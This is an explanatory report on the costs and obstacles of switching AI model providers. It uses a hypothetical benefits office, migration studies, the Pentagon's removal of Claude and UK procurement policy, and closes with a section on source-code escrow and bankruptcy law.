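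Fast progress makes H short. If a rival's lead will last only six months, that lead has to be worth more than $100,000 a month to recover $600,000. Large savings still persuade some companies to switch. The startup Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). Others switch whether or not it saves money, as the Pentagon did after its falling-out with Anthropic.

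### What the office would have to rebuild

Much of the work is the same whether the office moves to its provider's next model or to a rival's.

| What the office has built | Provider's own successor | Rival's model |
|---|---|---|
| Test letters and required facts | Carry over | Carry over |
| Prompts | Retest and adjust | Retest and adjust, sometimes more heavily |
| Tool connections | Mostly carry over | Adapt |
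| Search index | Stays if the embedding model stays | Rebuild, or keep buying embeddings from the old provider |
| Fine-tuned version | Train again | Train again |
| Approval | Repeat | Repeat, and vet the new supplier |
| Staff habits | Some relearning | Some relearning |

Test sets are the easiest part to move to another model, because the office owns the letters and the list of facts that each summary must contain. Some companies tune their tests to one model's behavior, which makes the tests harder to reuse with another. The office can avoid this by checking summaries only for the required facts, whatever the wording.

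Tool connections let a model use other software, such as a claimant database. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) says that MCP, a shared standard for these connections, lowers the cost of moving them to another provider, though logins and model settings still differ. Anything the provider stores for the customer, such as a model's memory of earlier work, is harder to move.

A search index lets the model look up relevant documents, such as benefit rules. An embedding model builds the index by turning each passage into a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. Lists from different embedding models can't be compared, so if the office switches embedding models, it has to process every document again. This takes computing time but little labor. The office must then check that searches still find the right rules.

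Fine-tuning hardly carries over from one model to another. Ren Zhang, who leads AI products at PayPal, told VentureBeat that the company had decided to fine-tune less, partly because the work has to be redone for each new model.

Approvals for one model don't carry over to its replacement, and a new supplier requires extra checks on privacy, security and licensing. Legal limits on what cloud companies can charge departing customers don't shorten this process. The cost of changing staff habits is harder to estimate. Clerks who are used to the old model always putting the deadline in the last sentence may miss one in the first.

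*When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) measured the programming work of switching models by examining thousands of changes that developers made to public projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site, when OpenAI, Anthropic or Google retired a model. The median change added 6 lines of code where the project used only prompts, 63 where the model used tools, 155 where it used a search index, and 693 where the developers had fine-tuned it. Most of the projects were small, and only 4.5% of the changes mentioned a set of tests. For an office that has to approve its service, adding six lines of code would be the smallest part of the work of switching.

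### How retirement weakens lock-in

Suppose $450,000 of the office's $600,000 pays for work it would have to do for any new model, including the provider's own successor. When the provider retires the old model, the office has to spend that $450,000 whether it stays or leaves. Leaving then costs $150,000 more than staying, and the most the incumbent can overcharge falls from $25,000 to $6,250 a month.

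A rival model whose better summaries saved $10,000 a month of clerks' time would be worth $240,000 over 24 months. That wouldn't justify paying $600,000 to switch in the middle of the current model's life, but it would justify paying an extra $150,000 to switch when that model is retired. A lower price alone wouldn't justify switching even then, because a free model would save slightly less than $150,000.

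At that point, the difference between the cost of moving to the provider's next model and the cost of leaving keeps the customer in place. If a provider made each successor behave almost exactly like the model before it, moving to the successor might cost $50,000, and leaving would cost $550,000 more. Customers would welcome the easy upgrade, but it would also lock them in.

Even successive models from the same provider can perform differently on the same tasks. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, put 900 test questions to three OpenAI models, 50 times each. Moving from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 raised the average score on all three benchmarks, by 1.9 to 7.3 percentage points. But on 5.0% to 8.3% of the questions in each benchmark, performance got reliably worse, meaning that the success rate fell by at least 20 points and by more than chance would explain. The next model, GPT-5.6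 Sol, scored 3.9 points lower than GPT-5.5 on following instructions. Ignoring small formatting errors removed almost all of that drop, but such errors can still break a customer's software. An office that stays with the same provider therefore still needs to test each new model.

Few developers switch providers when they change models. In Kim's data, 8% of the migrations that named a new model went to another provider, while 68–74% stayed with the same one and 16% added a second provider alongside the first. Lock-in isn't the only possible reason. Most of these projects could have switched by changing a few lines of code, so many developers may have stayed because they liked their provider.

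Haste probably also contributed. An estimated 82% of the migrations came after the old model had shut down, when the recommended successor is the quickest repair. Developers who moved before the shutdown changed provider in 13% of cases, compared with 7% for those who moved afterward. This difference would be expected if comparing suppliers takes time, though Kim treats the two rates as the same. Short notice can therefore remove much of the freedom to switch providers that a model's retirement brings. The benefits office already can't finish its usual tests within 60 days' notice, and vetting a new supplier could delay it further.

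### Whether models are interchangeable

Many companies send their requests through a gateway, a program that sits between their software and several providers, so that an engineer can change models by editing one line. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) predicts that such tools will lower switching costs over time, except where a product relies on one model's features or on fine-tuning. A gateway makes it easy to reach another model, but the evidence is mixed on whether a company's existing prompts will work on it.

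Verint, which sells customer service software, had encouraging results when it looked for a new model to run its question-answering system. The system handles 5.3 million chats a month and ran on Claude 3 Haiku until that model neared retirement. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company tested 11 possible replacements with the existing prompt. Two open-weight models from OpenAI couldn't reliably produce the required output format, so the company ruled them out. A third model had the same fault until the team added examples to the prompt. Most of the rest answered more questions correctly than the old model did. Rewriting the prompt, by hand or with automatic tools, brought no clear improvement.

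Verint switched from Anthropic to models from Amazon and the Chinese company Alibaba. Anthropic's successor model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, had the best accuracy, but it cost more and wasn't available in all the regions Verint needed. Verint's list had only 11 models because it had already rejected many others over bias, data location, licensing or hosting costs. A public office with strict data rules might reject more models in vetting than in testing.

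Tursio, whose software turns plain-language questions into database searches, had trouble changing models even though it stayed with the same provider. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) reports that the prompts Tursio had written for OpenAI's GPT-4-32k passed all its tests on that model, but only 98% on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview. The newer models invented column names and left out filters that the old one had inferred. After Tursio rewrote its prompts with more explicit instructions, GPT-4.1 passed every test. The comparison favors the old model because Tursio had spent two years fitting its prompts to it, but long-running services are usually in that position.

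Controlled experiments have also given mixed results. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) tested prompts tuned for one model on chess puzzles by giving them unchanged to other models. The prompts helped in 31 of 49 pairings and hurt in 16. One prompt improved the results of all seven other models, while the prompt that had helped its own model most worsened the results of five others. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), swapping prompts between models in a similar way lowered accuracy on a logical inference test by 1.4% on average and left about 90% of individual answers unchanged.

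A prompt written for one model often works tolerably with another on the first day, and nobody can tell which answers have changed without testing them. The small average losses support the view that models are becoming interchangeable for casual use, but they are little help to the benefits office, because it spends its 16 weeks finding the letters that a new model gets wrong.

### How often companies switch

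In October 2026, VentureBeat, a technology news site, surveyed people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. Marshall reports that 47% said their company had replaced the model in a working system in the past year. Of those, 70% said the change took at least a few weeks of extra engineering, and 13% said it took almost none. Performance held up or improved in 55% of cases, and in the other 45% the company had to rework the software or go back to the old model. The question covered any change of model, so many of these companies may have stayed with the same provider.

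Sellers of AI products report gloomier figures. The automation company Zapier surveyed 500 US executives, and about 89% had expected they could change AI vendor within a month, but only 42% of those who had tried called it smooth, according to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *企業換AI供應商落差大 僅四成順利轉移引發綁架警訊* (2026). The two figures measure different things, since a change can be quick and still go badly. In an IBM survey, about 70% of executives said that changing their main AI vendor or model would be difficult, according to クラウド Watch's *経営層の約7割が「主要なAIベンダーやAIモデルを切り替えることは難しい」と回答、IBM調査* (2026). Both companies can profit from customers' fear of lock-in, and opinions about difficulty are weaker evidence than records of what companies did.

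*Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) reports a survey of 100 large companies by a16z, a venture capital firm that owns shares in OpenAI. It found that 81% were testing or using at least three families of models, while less than a year earlier the share was 68%. Wang, Kahl and Xu nevertheless think that switching costs are rising, because some companies keep older OpenAI models that still work well enough.

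*Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) found that applications on OpenRouter commonly use several models at once. This is compatible with lock-in, because a company can use three suppliers for three tasks and be locked in to each of them. OpenRouter's customers also reach many models through one connection, so switching is probably easiest for them.

Only 3% of the migrations in Kim's study took place in software that already had a gateway or something similar, and 70% of those still came after the shutdown. Kim concludes that a gateway makes the repair smaller, but the median migration in the study added 20 lines with a gateway and 8 without. Larger projects are probably more likely to have gateways, which would explain the difference. For a critical service, a gateway saves little work unless a second model has already passed the tests for the same task. Manufacturers have long kept a second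 supplier ready for essential parts, and an office that did the same with models would do much of the work of switching in advance.

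## Public-sector lock-in

A public office takes longer than a company to leave a supplier, even when the technical work is the same. The office usually has to invite bids, put the new system through a security review and keep its service running in the meantime, whereas a company can sign with a second supplier whenever it likes.

### What slows public buyers down

Kanishka Narayan, a minister in the UK's technology department, told Parliament in May 2026 that departments must award contracts through fair and open competition, according to Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2026). Competition gives rivals a chance and protects taxpayers from favoritism, but running a tender takes up part of the notice period. Suppose the benefits office needs 12 weeks to run a tender before it can start its 16 weeks of tests. Six months' notice would leave about ten weeks to spare without the tender,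 but with it the notice would be two weeks too short, and the backlog would reach 80,000 letters.

Security accreditation, the formal approval to run a system on a protected network, adds more time. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, described software changes at the Pentagon as "excruciating". She said even installing Microsoft Office takes many months.

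Public contracts can also be long. In March 2026 the UK tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs, gave Amazon's cloud division a ten-year contract. Some Claude models now stay available for about a year, so an office with a contract of that length might replace its model ten times before inviting bids again.

Some public duties can't be interrupted. Unlike a shop that can switch off a faulty chatbot, a benefits office has to keep handling claims while it changes supplier.

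### Britain's cloud contracts

Regulators worried about public-sector lock-in long before chatbots. In July 2013 a UK competition authority, the Office of Fair Trading (OFT), opened an inquiry into the supply of information technology to the public sector. The OFT argued that public buyers had to design their contracts to promote competition.

In 2024 the UK government's Central Digital and Data Office warned that Amazon and Microsoft already dominated the government's cloud spending. It feared that the public sector could lose its ability to negotiate favorable terms within a decade, according to IT Brew's *Cloud lock in could entrench AWS and Azure across UK government* (2024). Amazon had won 76% more in government contracts in the 2022–23 financial year than in the year before. *Britain's US cloud habit is now a billion-pound risk* (Stan, 2026) reports that 95% of UK public bodies bought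 services from the largest cloud companies in 2023–24.

Amazon was the only bidder for the UK tax authority's £472 million contract. MPs on a House of Commons committee treated the contract as a leading example of market failure, according to Computer Weekly's *SIT Committee urges Palantir exit in push to end US cloud grip*. Laws that require open competition can't make rivals bid. Rivals may stay away because they expect switching costs to favor the incumbent, though a single bid could also mean that few companies can handle a contract that large.

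Digital Health's *MPs call for NHS to rely on UK tech firms* reports that Samantha Niblett, a Labour MP, said, citing the Cabinet Office, that the government had spent £1.9 billion on Microsoft licenses in the first five months of a new agreement. Spending under the agreement is expected to reach £9 billion over several years. These sums show dependence, but not how much of the spending is due to lock-in, since many offices might choose Microsoft's software again even if leaving were free.

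The UK government doesn't have good records of what it buys. It spends over £26 billion a year on digital technology, but Joe Hill of the think tank Re:State told MPs that nobody maps the spending comprehensively, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026). The committee said the public sector depends on suppliers including Palantir, Microsoft and Amazon, and called the government "worryingly comfortable" with this dependence.

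### Claude on classified networks

The Pentagon's removal of Claude is the best-documented public case of a government dropping an AI model. In late 2024, Anthropic became the first AI company to meet the Pentagon's security requirements for classified networks. It announced a $200 million defense contract in July 2025. Until early 2026, Claude was the only large language model publicly known to run on those networks.

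Claude's work there resembled the benefits office's. It turned large amounts of unstructured information into readable intelligence and, according to Lauren Kahn, was not connected to anything that could fire a weapon. Its output still informed people who made decisions about using weapons, since the military uses AI tools to plan operations and choose targets.

Much of this work ran through the Maven Smart System, a platform for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting from the data company Palantir. Maven had already lost one AI supplier, Google, which was the main industry partner when the Pentagon launched the underlying project in 2017. Google withdrew a year later after thousands of its employees protested, as Toh and Mullins (2026) recount in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, and Palantir took over its contract. Taxpayers funded the platform's development, but Palantir now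 owns it and licenses it to the military.

### The order to remove Claude

Anthropic wanted contract terms that barred the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on using the software for all lawful purposes and set a deadline of Friday, February 27, 2026. About an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered the whole federal government to stop using Anthropic's technology.

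Shortly afterward, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on X that the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that threaten national security. He also declared that no military contractor could do any business with the company, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026).

Sources date the designation differently because it happened in steps. A Reuters report in Air Force Times dates it to March 3. Rozouvan and Barton, in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*, date the Pentagon's letter to March 4. Scientific American reported that the formal notice reached Anthropic on Thursday, March 5.

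Trump gave the military six months to phase out Claude. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had discussed a "smooth transition" with the Pentagon and said it was a priority that troops not lose important tools during major combat operations, according to Fortune's *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The military kept using Claude during the conflict with Iran, even after Anthropic was designated a supply chain risk. The phase-out gave the Pentagon time to test a replacement while the old model still worked, which customers don't have when a model is suddenly suspended.

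### What users and contractors had to redo

Installing another model was quick, but changing everything that people had built around Claude was slow. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping models was simple, and OpenAI announced a deal for the classified networks within hours of the blacklisting.

Maven used many prompts and workflows, or chains of automated tasks, that developers had built with Claude Code. One person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Palantir would have to replace the model and rebuild parts of its software. Other developers faced losing the agents they had made to search large collections of data. Some staff went back to doing such searches by hand with tools like Microsoft Excel.

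The new systems also needed approval. One contractor told Reuters that recertification could take months. Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, estimated 12 to 18 months when a new system replaces an existing one. If recertification took the benefits office 12 months and the phase-out lasted six, the office would have no approved model for 26 weeks, and more than a million letters would go unread.

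Staff who knew Claude's typical mistakes would also have to learn those of its successor. Lauren Kahn worried that people would trust the new tool too much at first. They would keep checking for Claude's errors while the replacement made different ones.

Some staff were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still using Claude to build workflows. The chief information officer of one federal agency also planned to delay, betting that the government and Anthropic would settle before the six months ran out. Contractors had to choose between committing to a rival and keeping the ability to return to Claude quickly.

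### How far the Pentagon got

Colonel Arlon Smith confirmed on March 20 that the Marine Corps would not use Claude in Maven. But in June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements across its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). The Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to find and remove all Anthropic products by September 1, ahead of the Pentagon's deadline, according to TechNews' *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026).

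On September 10, Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, told reporters that about 90% of classified AI workloads had moved off Anthropic (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said all the Maven work had moved "months ago" and the rest would follow by the end of the month. If the six-month period began in early March, it had already ended when he spoke.

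The 90% figure is hard to interpret because Michael didn't say whether it counted systems, users or requests, and the remaining 10% may include the hardest cases. The Pentagon was also defending the designation in court, so it had a reason to present the removal as painless.

The BBC reported in October that Claude was still in Maven after the deadline, which contradicts Michael's account unless the two meant different parts of the platform. Toh and Mullins wrote on October 26 that it was unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement. Their evidence that the military was struggling to remove Claude is weaker because it comes from news reports published in March.

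Opinions of the replacements changed. In March, one contractor told Reuters that Claude was the best model and that xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. In September, Michael said that Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster than either. Both accounts could be true, since six months is a long time in this market, but Michael, unlike Reuters' sources, was describing other people's opinions rather than his own work.

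One official told the news site DefenseScoop that a task that took four hours on government systems could be done in 20 minutes with Claude at home. The official blamed the government platform, GenAI.mil, which offered no API access and no way to build agents. Adding Claude to that platform wouldn't have fixed either problem, so the comparison isn't a strong argument for Claude itself.

### Two courts, two rulings

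Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for the company, finding that its products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that the designation was unlawful retaliation, according to Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*.

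On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1. The majority found it reasonable for the Pentagon to act after Anthropic refused to allow certain uses, and rejected the retaliation claim, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic said it was considering an appeal to the full court.

| Measure against Anthropic | Outcome in court by the end of September 2026 |
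|---|---|
| Designation at issue in San Francisco | Struck down |
| Designation at issue in Washington | Upheld |
| Trump's ban across the federal government | Blocked |
| Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic | Blocked |

The blacklisting from military contracts therefore stood, but the president's ban no longer applied to civilian agencies. The August ruling came exactly six months after Trump's announcement, and an agency that had obeyed promptly had probably paid for a replacement by then. The official who had delayed, expecting a settlement, was wrong about the settlement but would have avoided that expense. If agencies conclude that delay works to their advantage, they will take longer to carry out the next removal order.

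Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the Washington opinion, based it partly on continuity, citing the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. Any hosted model carries that risk.

Excluding one company may not remove the risk that a supplier will limit how its model is used. OpenAI first accepted the Pentagon's terms, then added limits on surveillance after a public backlash, according to Scientific American. Michael said the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model, whoever made it, and that its first aim was now to have several.

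### Was the Pentagon locked in?

On an optimistic reading, lock-in was surmountable. The Pentagon moved about 90% of its classified work within 28 weeks of Trump's announcement and expected to finish about seven months after it. Saunders had expected certification alone to take at least a year. Maven looked like one of the hardest systems to convert, but Michael said it was among the first to finish. Accreditation can evidently go faster when senior officials want it to.

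Seven months can also be seen as slow for a buyer with so many advantages. The president had ordered the change, staff feared for their careers if they refused, OpenAI had a deal ready on the first day, and the old model kept running throughout. Nobody has published what the removal cost, so the official account omits the money spent by Palantir and other contractors and the hours lost to working in Excel.

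The slow reading seems the better guide for ordinary public bodies. If the benefits office lost its model without warning and needed the same 28 weeks to replace it, 1.12 million letters would go unread. There would be no backlog if the old model kept running during the change. The Pentagon could take seven months because it didn't lose Claude on the first day.

Neither reading shows how strong the lock-in was. Many users who resisted the order thought Claude was better than its rivals, so some of their reluctance was loyalty to a product they liked. The order also took the decision away from anyone who might have weighed the benefits of leaving against the cost of switching.

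The Pentagon also replaced only one part of Maven. Palantir still owned the platform, held the contracts and did the conversion. Its position may even be stronger, since it has shown it can put another company's model into Maven, while the military would find it much harder to replace Maven itself. Toh and Mullins cite a 2025 Register report that the US Navy could not move a custom cloud system off Microsoft's Azure without rebuilding it. They want the government to rebuild its own expertise, starting with the data systems that feed the models, even though this would be expensive and inefficient at first.

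The benefits office could be in a similar position if its software supplier could change models fairly easily but the office was still tied to the software.

### British offices and American models

The US government could order its own staff to stop using an American model, but other governments can lose access to one because of a decision in Washington, as the June 2026 order on Fable 5 showed. In a July 7 report, the Commons science committee cited that order and later limits on OpenAI's newest models when it warned that Britain "may not be able to count on its allies" for such technology, according to eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence*.

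Computer Weekly reported in November 2026 that ten of eleven AI tools in the Cabinet Office, the department at the center of the UK government, run on US models, and that the continuity plans had been withheld. There may be a good reason to keep such plans private, because they could show an attacker which services have no backup. But the government could disclose whether each tool has a plan, how long the work could continue without the model, and when staff last rehearsed the plan. Without those facts, outsiders can't tell how serious it would be to lose the ten tools.

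The government has argued that it can change models easily because its Humphrey tools for civil servants use models that it pays for as it goes, through existing cloud contracts, according to a June 2025 Guardian story copied in News Sniffer's *UK government rollout of Humphrey AI tool raises fears*. This is an advantage over a long license for one model, because no contract penalizes the change. But the department still has to test the new model, and the arrangement depends on the large cloud companies whose hold on public buyers the MPs were criticizing. If all the models on offer are American, swapping them also gives little protection against an American export order.

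Buying from British companies would reduce that political risk, and the government has announced a £1.1 billion plan for AI chips, computing power and skills. But buying British wouldn't necessarily reduce lock-in, because a British supplier with a proprietary system and no serious rivals could be just as hard to leave. An open-weight model can help with both problems, because the office keeps its own copy.

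### Procurement rules against lock-in

The *Rewiring the state* committee wants the government's digital service to produce a strategy to end lock-in, with quarterly progress reports and targets for spreading contracts among suppliers. Public bodies would have to give priority to open-source tools, whose code anyone may inspect and reuse. A public dashboard would list the value, licensing terms and break clauses of each cloud contract.

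A break clause lets the buyer end a contract early on a set date. The committee wants the National Health Service to use the February 2027 break clause in its data platform contract with Palantir, and to publish a fully costed exit plan by the end of 2026. Publishing the plan first is sensible, since the right to leave is of little use until the buyer knows what would replace the system and how much the move would cost.

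The dashboard is probably the easiest proposal to carry out, and it would show officials which contracts were approaching a break. The preference for open source is riskier if departments apply it mechanically, because a department that cannot maintain an open-source tool itself may end up dependent on a single contractor.

The government doesn't have to adopt any of the recommendations. Bill McCluggage, a former deputy government chief information officer, told Computer Weekly that he would be surprised if more than a handful became policy in any meaningful timeframe.

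In April 2025, the US Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies' spending, issued memo M-25-22. It tells agencies buying AI to protect themselves from lock-in with contract terms on moving data and models elsewhere, handing over knowledge to the agency, and clear pricing. For the benefits office, such terms could let it recover its stored summaries in a usable format, along with the instructions the supplier had written for the model.

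The memo covers only tenders from about October 2025 onward, so a long contract signed earlier can fall outside it until renewal. It also excludes national security systems, so it would not have helped the Pentagon on its classified networks.

M-25-22 replaced a memo on the same subject that was only about six months old, and a later administration or budget director could replace it just as quickly. An agency should therefore check the current instructions before relying on M-25-22. Terms in a signed contract are safer, because withdrawing the memo wouldn't cancel them.

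Portability is also harder to enforce for a hosted model than for data. A provider that keeps its weights private is unlikely to hand them over under a general portability clause, so the agency would probably keep its letters, prompts and test results but lose the model. To get the model, the agency would need a separate agreement, made before anything went wrong, that set out who held a copy and when the agency could have it.

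## Source-code escrow

In a source-code escrow agreement, the seller deposits a program's source code with a neutral agent, who gives it to the customer if the seller goes out of business or stops maintaining the program. Software buyers have made these agreements since the 1970s, when the software industry began to grow rapidly in the United States.

Programmers write and edit source code, which a tool called a compiler translates into object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. Sellers usually deliver only the object code, because the source code would show competitors how the product works. Raymond (2007), in *Software Licenses, Source Code Escrows, and Trustee Powers*, compares object code to a finished meal and source code to the recipe. If the maker of a benefits office's payroll program went bankrupt and the tax rules then changed, someone would need the source code to update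 the program.

Escrow is common, according to survey results published by Iron Mountain, which sold escrow services. In *Results of CIO Survey Demonstrate Importance of Technology Escrow Verification* (2009), 62% of 174 technology and business leaders said their companies always or sometimes included escrow in software agreements. Iron Mountain's own customers may have raised the figure. An earlier account by the company (2008) put the number of respondents at 209, including 35 of its customers and prospects.

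### From deposit to release

1. The seller, the customer and an escrow agent sign an escrow contract alongside the software license. Some sellers instead sign one master contract with the agent and add customers to it later. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *Contract Corner* (2014), advises customers to read the master contract, because its release terms may differ from the ones they negotiated.
2. The seller deposits the source code and whatever else a programmer would need to work on it.
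3. The agent or an outside expert may verify the deposit, for example by trying to build the program from it.
4. The seller deposits new versions as the program changes.
5. If a release event occurs, the customer asks the agent in writing for the deposit, and the agent informs the seller.
6. If the seller doesn't object within a set period, the agent hands over a copy. If it does object, the agent usually keeps the deposit until the two sides settle the dispute, often through arbitration, a private hearing with a binding result.
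7. On release, a license to the source code takes effect. It normally lets the customer maintain the program for its own use, but not sell the code or show it to others.

Štorha's 2020 master's thesis at the University of Latvia, *Software source code escrow agreement and legal obstacles of its execution*, lists the usual events that trigger release of the code: the seller closes, becomes insolvent, files for bankruptcy, or fails to maintain the software and doesn't fix this within the agreed time. Some contracts add the sale of the company to one of the customer's competitors.

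Escrow keeps a program usable only if the deposit is complete, up to date and sufficient to rebuild it. The customer must also be able to prove in time that an event triggering release has occurred, have a legal right to use the code, and find people who can work on it.

### Whether the deposit works

A programmer who receives only the code may be unable to use it. Štorha's list of what a deposit should hold includes build instructions, design documents, configuration settings, the compiler, and the libraries of ready-made code that the program uses. A reasonably skilled programmer should be able to maintain the software from the deposit alone. If the payroll program's maker deposited all its own code but left out one old library, the office could spend weeks looking for a copy.

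Iron Mountain's records suggest that most deposits are incomplete. In 2009 it reported that 66% were incomplete and 92% needed more input from programmers. Its later *Escrow verification services FAQ* gives an incomplete rate of more than 76% for deposits sent in for analysis. The company used these figures to advertise a service it was selling, and the 2009 announcement doesn't define "incomplete", so a missing document that the seller could email the next day might count the same as a missing compiler. Customers may also have asked for checks on the deposits that worried them most. But even if the true share were half as high, a customer with an unchecked deposit would face about a one-in-three risk that something was missing.

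The cheapest verification confirms that the files are readable and lists them. A stricter test compiles the source code, and the strictest runs the resulting program against a test plan and compares it with the program the customer uses. Iron Mountain's *A Cost Benefit Analysis of Software Escrow Verification* puts the typical price of verification at less than 5% of the cost of owning the software. Štorha considers the full test expensive and suggests paying an independent contractor to watch the seller prepare the deposit. In the 2009 survey, 46% of respondents considered the right to outside verification critical or very important.

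Deposits also go out of date. Iron Mountain estimates that a typical program gets a new version every 4 to 12 months and that an escrow agreement lasts more than five years, so the program may go through 5 to 15 versions during the agreement. Sellers of fast-changing software often resist depositing every version. Westermeier (2010), in *Strategies Relating to the U.S. Bankruptcy Laws and Information Technology*, suggests agreeing on a maximum number of deposits a year, as long as the deposited code stays close to the version in use.

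According to Westermeier, escrow arrangements most often collapse because nobody pays the agent's fees. A seller that is running out of money is likely to leave this bill unpaid, and its customers are also the most likely to need the deposit. He recommends a contract among the seller, the customer and the agent under which the agent warns the customer about missed payments. The customer can then pay the fees and deduct them from what it owes the seller.

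### Proving that a release event has occurred

It is easy to recognize when a company has closed, but companies can dispute whether one has failed to maintain its software. In *Exari Systems, Inc. et al v. Amazon Corporate LLC* (2015), Amazon was entitled to Exari's source code if Exari broke a substantial obligation under their license and didn't remedy the breach. The license sent disputes to the courts, while the escrow agreement sent them to arbitration in Boston. A federal judge chose the courts because the alleged breach concerned the license, but did not decide whether Exari had breached it.

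Under the standard procedure, the seller can delay release simply by objecting. Štorha sees this as a basic departure from ordinary escrow, in which the depositor gives up control of what it deposits. It is one of her main reasons for concluding that software escrow "rarely" serves its purpose.

Raymond describes an alternative called demand release. The agent hands over the code as soon as the customer asserts that a release event has occurred, and a seller that disagrees has to seek a remedy afterward. This shifts the risk to the seller, because a later remedy can't undo the disclosure. Sellers that accept such a clause may therefore insist on time to correct the fault before the customer can demand the code.

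Precise release events leave less room for dispute under either procedure. The payroll contract could name a failure to install new tax rates within 30 days of their publication, which both sides could check against a calendar. A vague condition such as "inadequate support" would invite a lawsuit over whether it had been met.

### When the seller goes bankrupt

When a company is in bankruptcy in the US, a trustee or the company's managers may reject a contract under which both sides still have important duties, if the court agrees that this helps the company. Most software licenses qualify, because the customer still has to protect the seller's secrets and the seller still has to provide maintenance.

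A federal appeals court applied this rule to a technology license in *Lubrizol* (1985). Lubrizol Enterprises had licensed the technology from Richmond Metal Finishers, which went bankrupt and rejected the license. The court held that Lubrizol had no right to keep using the technology and could only claim money from the bankrupt company. The judges conceded that their decision might make companies unwilling to deal with suppliers in financial difficulty, but said bankruptcy law didn't allow them to consider that. Raymond points out that weak suppliers suffered too, because they could no longer assure new customers of continued access.

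Congress responded in 1988 with section 365(n) of the Bankruptcy Code. If a bankrupt seller's trustee rejects a license to software or certain other intellectual property, the customer can treat the license as over and claim damages, which usually brings in very little, or it can keep the rights it had when the bankruptcy began, including rights under a supplementary agreement such as an escrow contract. A customer that keeps its rights must keep paying royalties and can't deduct its losses from them. The seller no longer has to maintain or update the software, so the customer needs the source code to do that itself.

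The US Supreme Court weakened *Lubrizol* further in 2019, when it ruled in a trademark case, *Mission Product v. Tempnology*, that a bankrupt company's rejection of a license doesn't revoke rights already granted under it.

Westermeier warns that a customer can't keep a right it never had, so he recommends that the license grant a right to the source code from the start, which the customer can exercise only after release. He advises setting the royalty in advance and considers 10–20% of the annual maintenance fee reasonable. At that rate, if the benefits office paid $50,000 a year for payroll maintenance, it would owe $5,000 to $10,000 a year after the seller stopped providing it.

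Many contracts name bankruptcy as a release event, which may be a mistake. Under section 365(e), a clause can't change a contract solely because one side has become insolvent or filed for bankruptcy. Westermeier thinks the 1988 law makes bankruptcy-triggered release enforceable. Raymond is less sure, because section 365(n) doesn't mention section 365(e) and he knew of no court decision that resolved the conflict. He suspects some sellers prefer bankruptcy as the only release event because they expect to be able to contest the release.

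A customer can easily avoid that argument by choosing other triggers, so it is better to follow Raymond's caution. The contract can provide for release when the trustee rejects the license, or when the seller stops correcting faults for any reason. Still, Štorha found that the standard forms of two large escrow agents, Iron Mountain and EscrowTech, listed bankruptcy as a release event.

Getting the code quickly is harder. A bankruptcy filing automatically freezes attempts to take the company's property, and a court may treat the deposited code as part of that property. In a case that reached a federal appeals court in 1987, the buyer Codex had to pay punitive damages because it ended its contract with a bankrupt computer supplier without first asking the bankruptcy court. Under section 365(n), a customer can make a written request while the trustee is deciding whether to keep the contract.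 The trustee must then either perform the contract or hand over the intellectual property it holds, and must not interfere with the customer's right to get the code from the agent. But if the trustee keeps the contract and performs it, the customer has little reason to demand the code and may have trouble keeping a copy it has already received.

The trustee might also sell the software. In 2003 a federal appeals court held that a bankrupt landlord could sell land free of the tenant's rights, and one lawyer warned that the same reasoning might apply to software customers. A district court later refused to follow that decision in another lease case, so the question was unsettled when Raymond wrote.

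Germany has no equivalent of section 365(n), but careful contract wording has protected a customer there. The contract entitled the customer to the source code, for a lump sum, if either side ended the agreement for good cause. The seller became insolvent and its administrator declined to continue the agreement, so the customer ended it and asked for the code. In 2005 the Federal Court of Justice ruled for the customer. It held that the rights had left the seller's assets before the insolvency, and that the transfer was triggered by the end of the agreement, which the contract didn't tie to insolvency.

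### Whether anyone can use the code

Morgan Lewis (2014) advises customers to ask whether they could use the source code before negotiating for it. A customer without the staff to maintain the code, or one that could buy a similar product elsewhere, may decide not to negotiate for it. Štorha goes too far in arguing that a customer able to write the software would have done so instead of buying a license. Companies often license programs they could write themselves, and changing a tax rate in a payroll system is much easier than writing the system.

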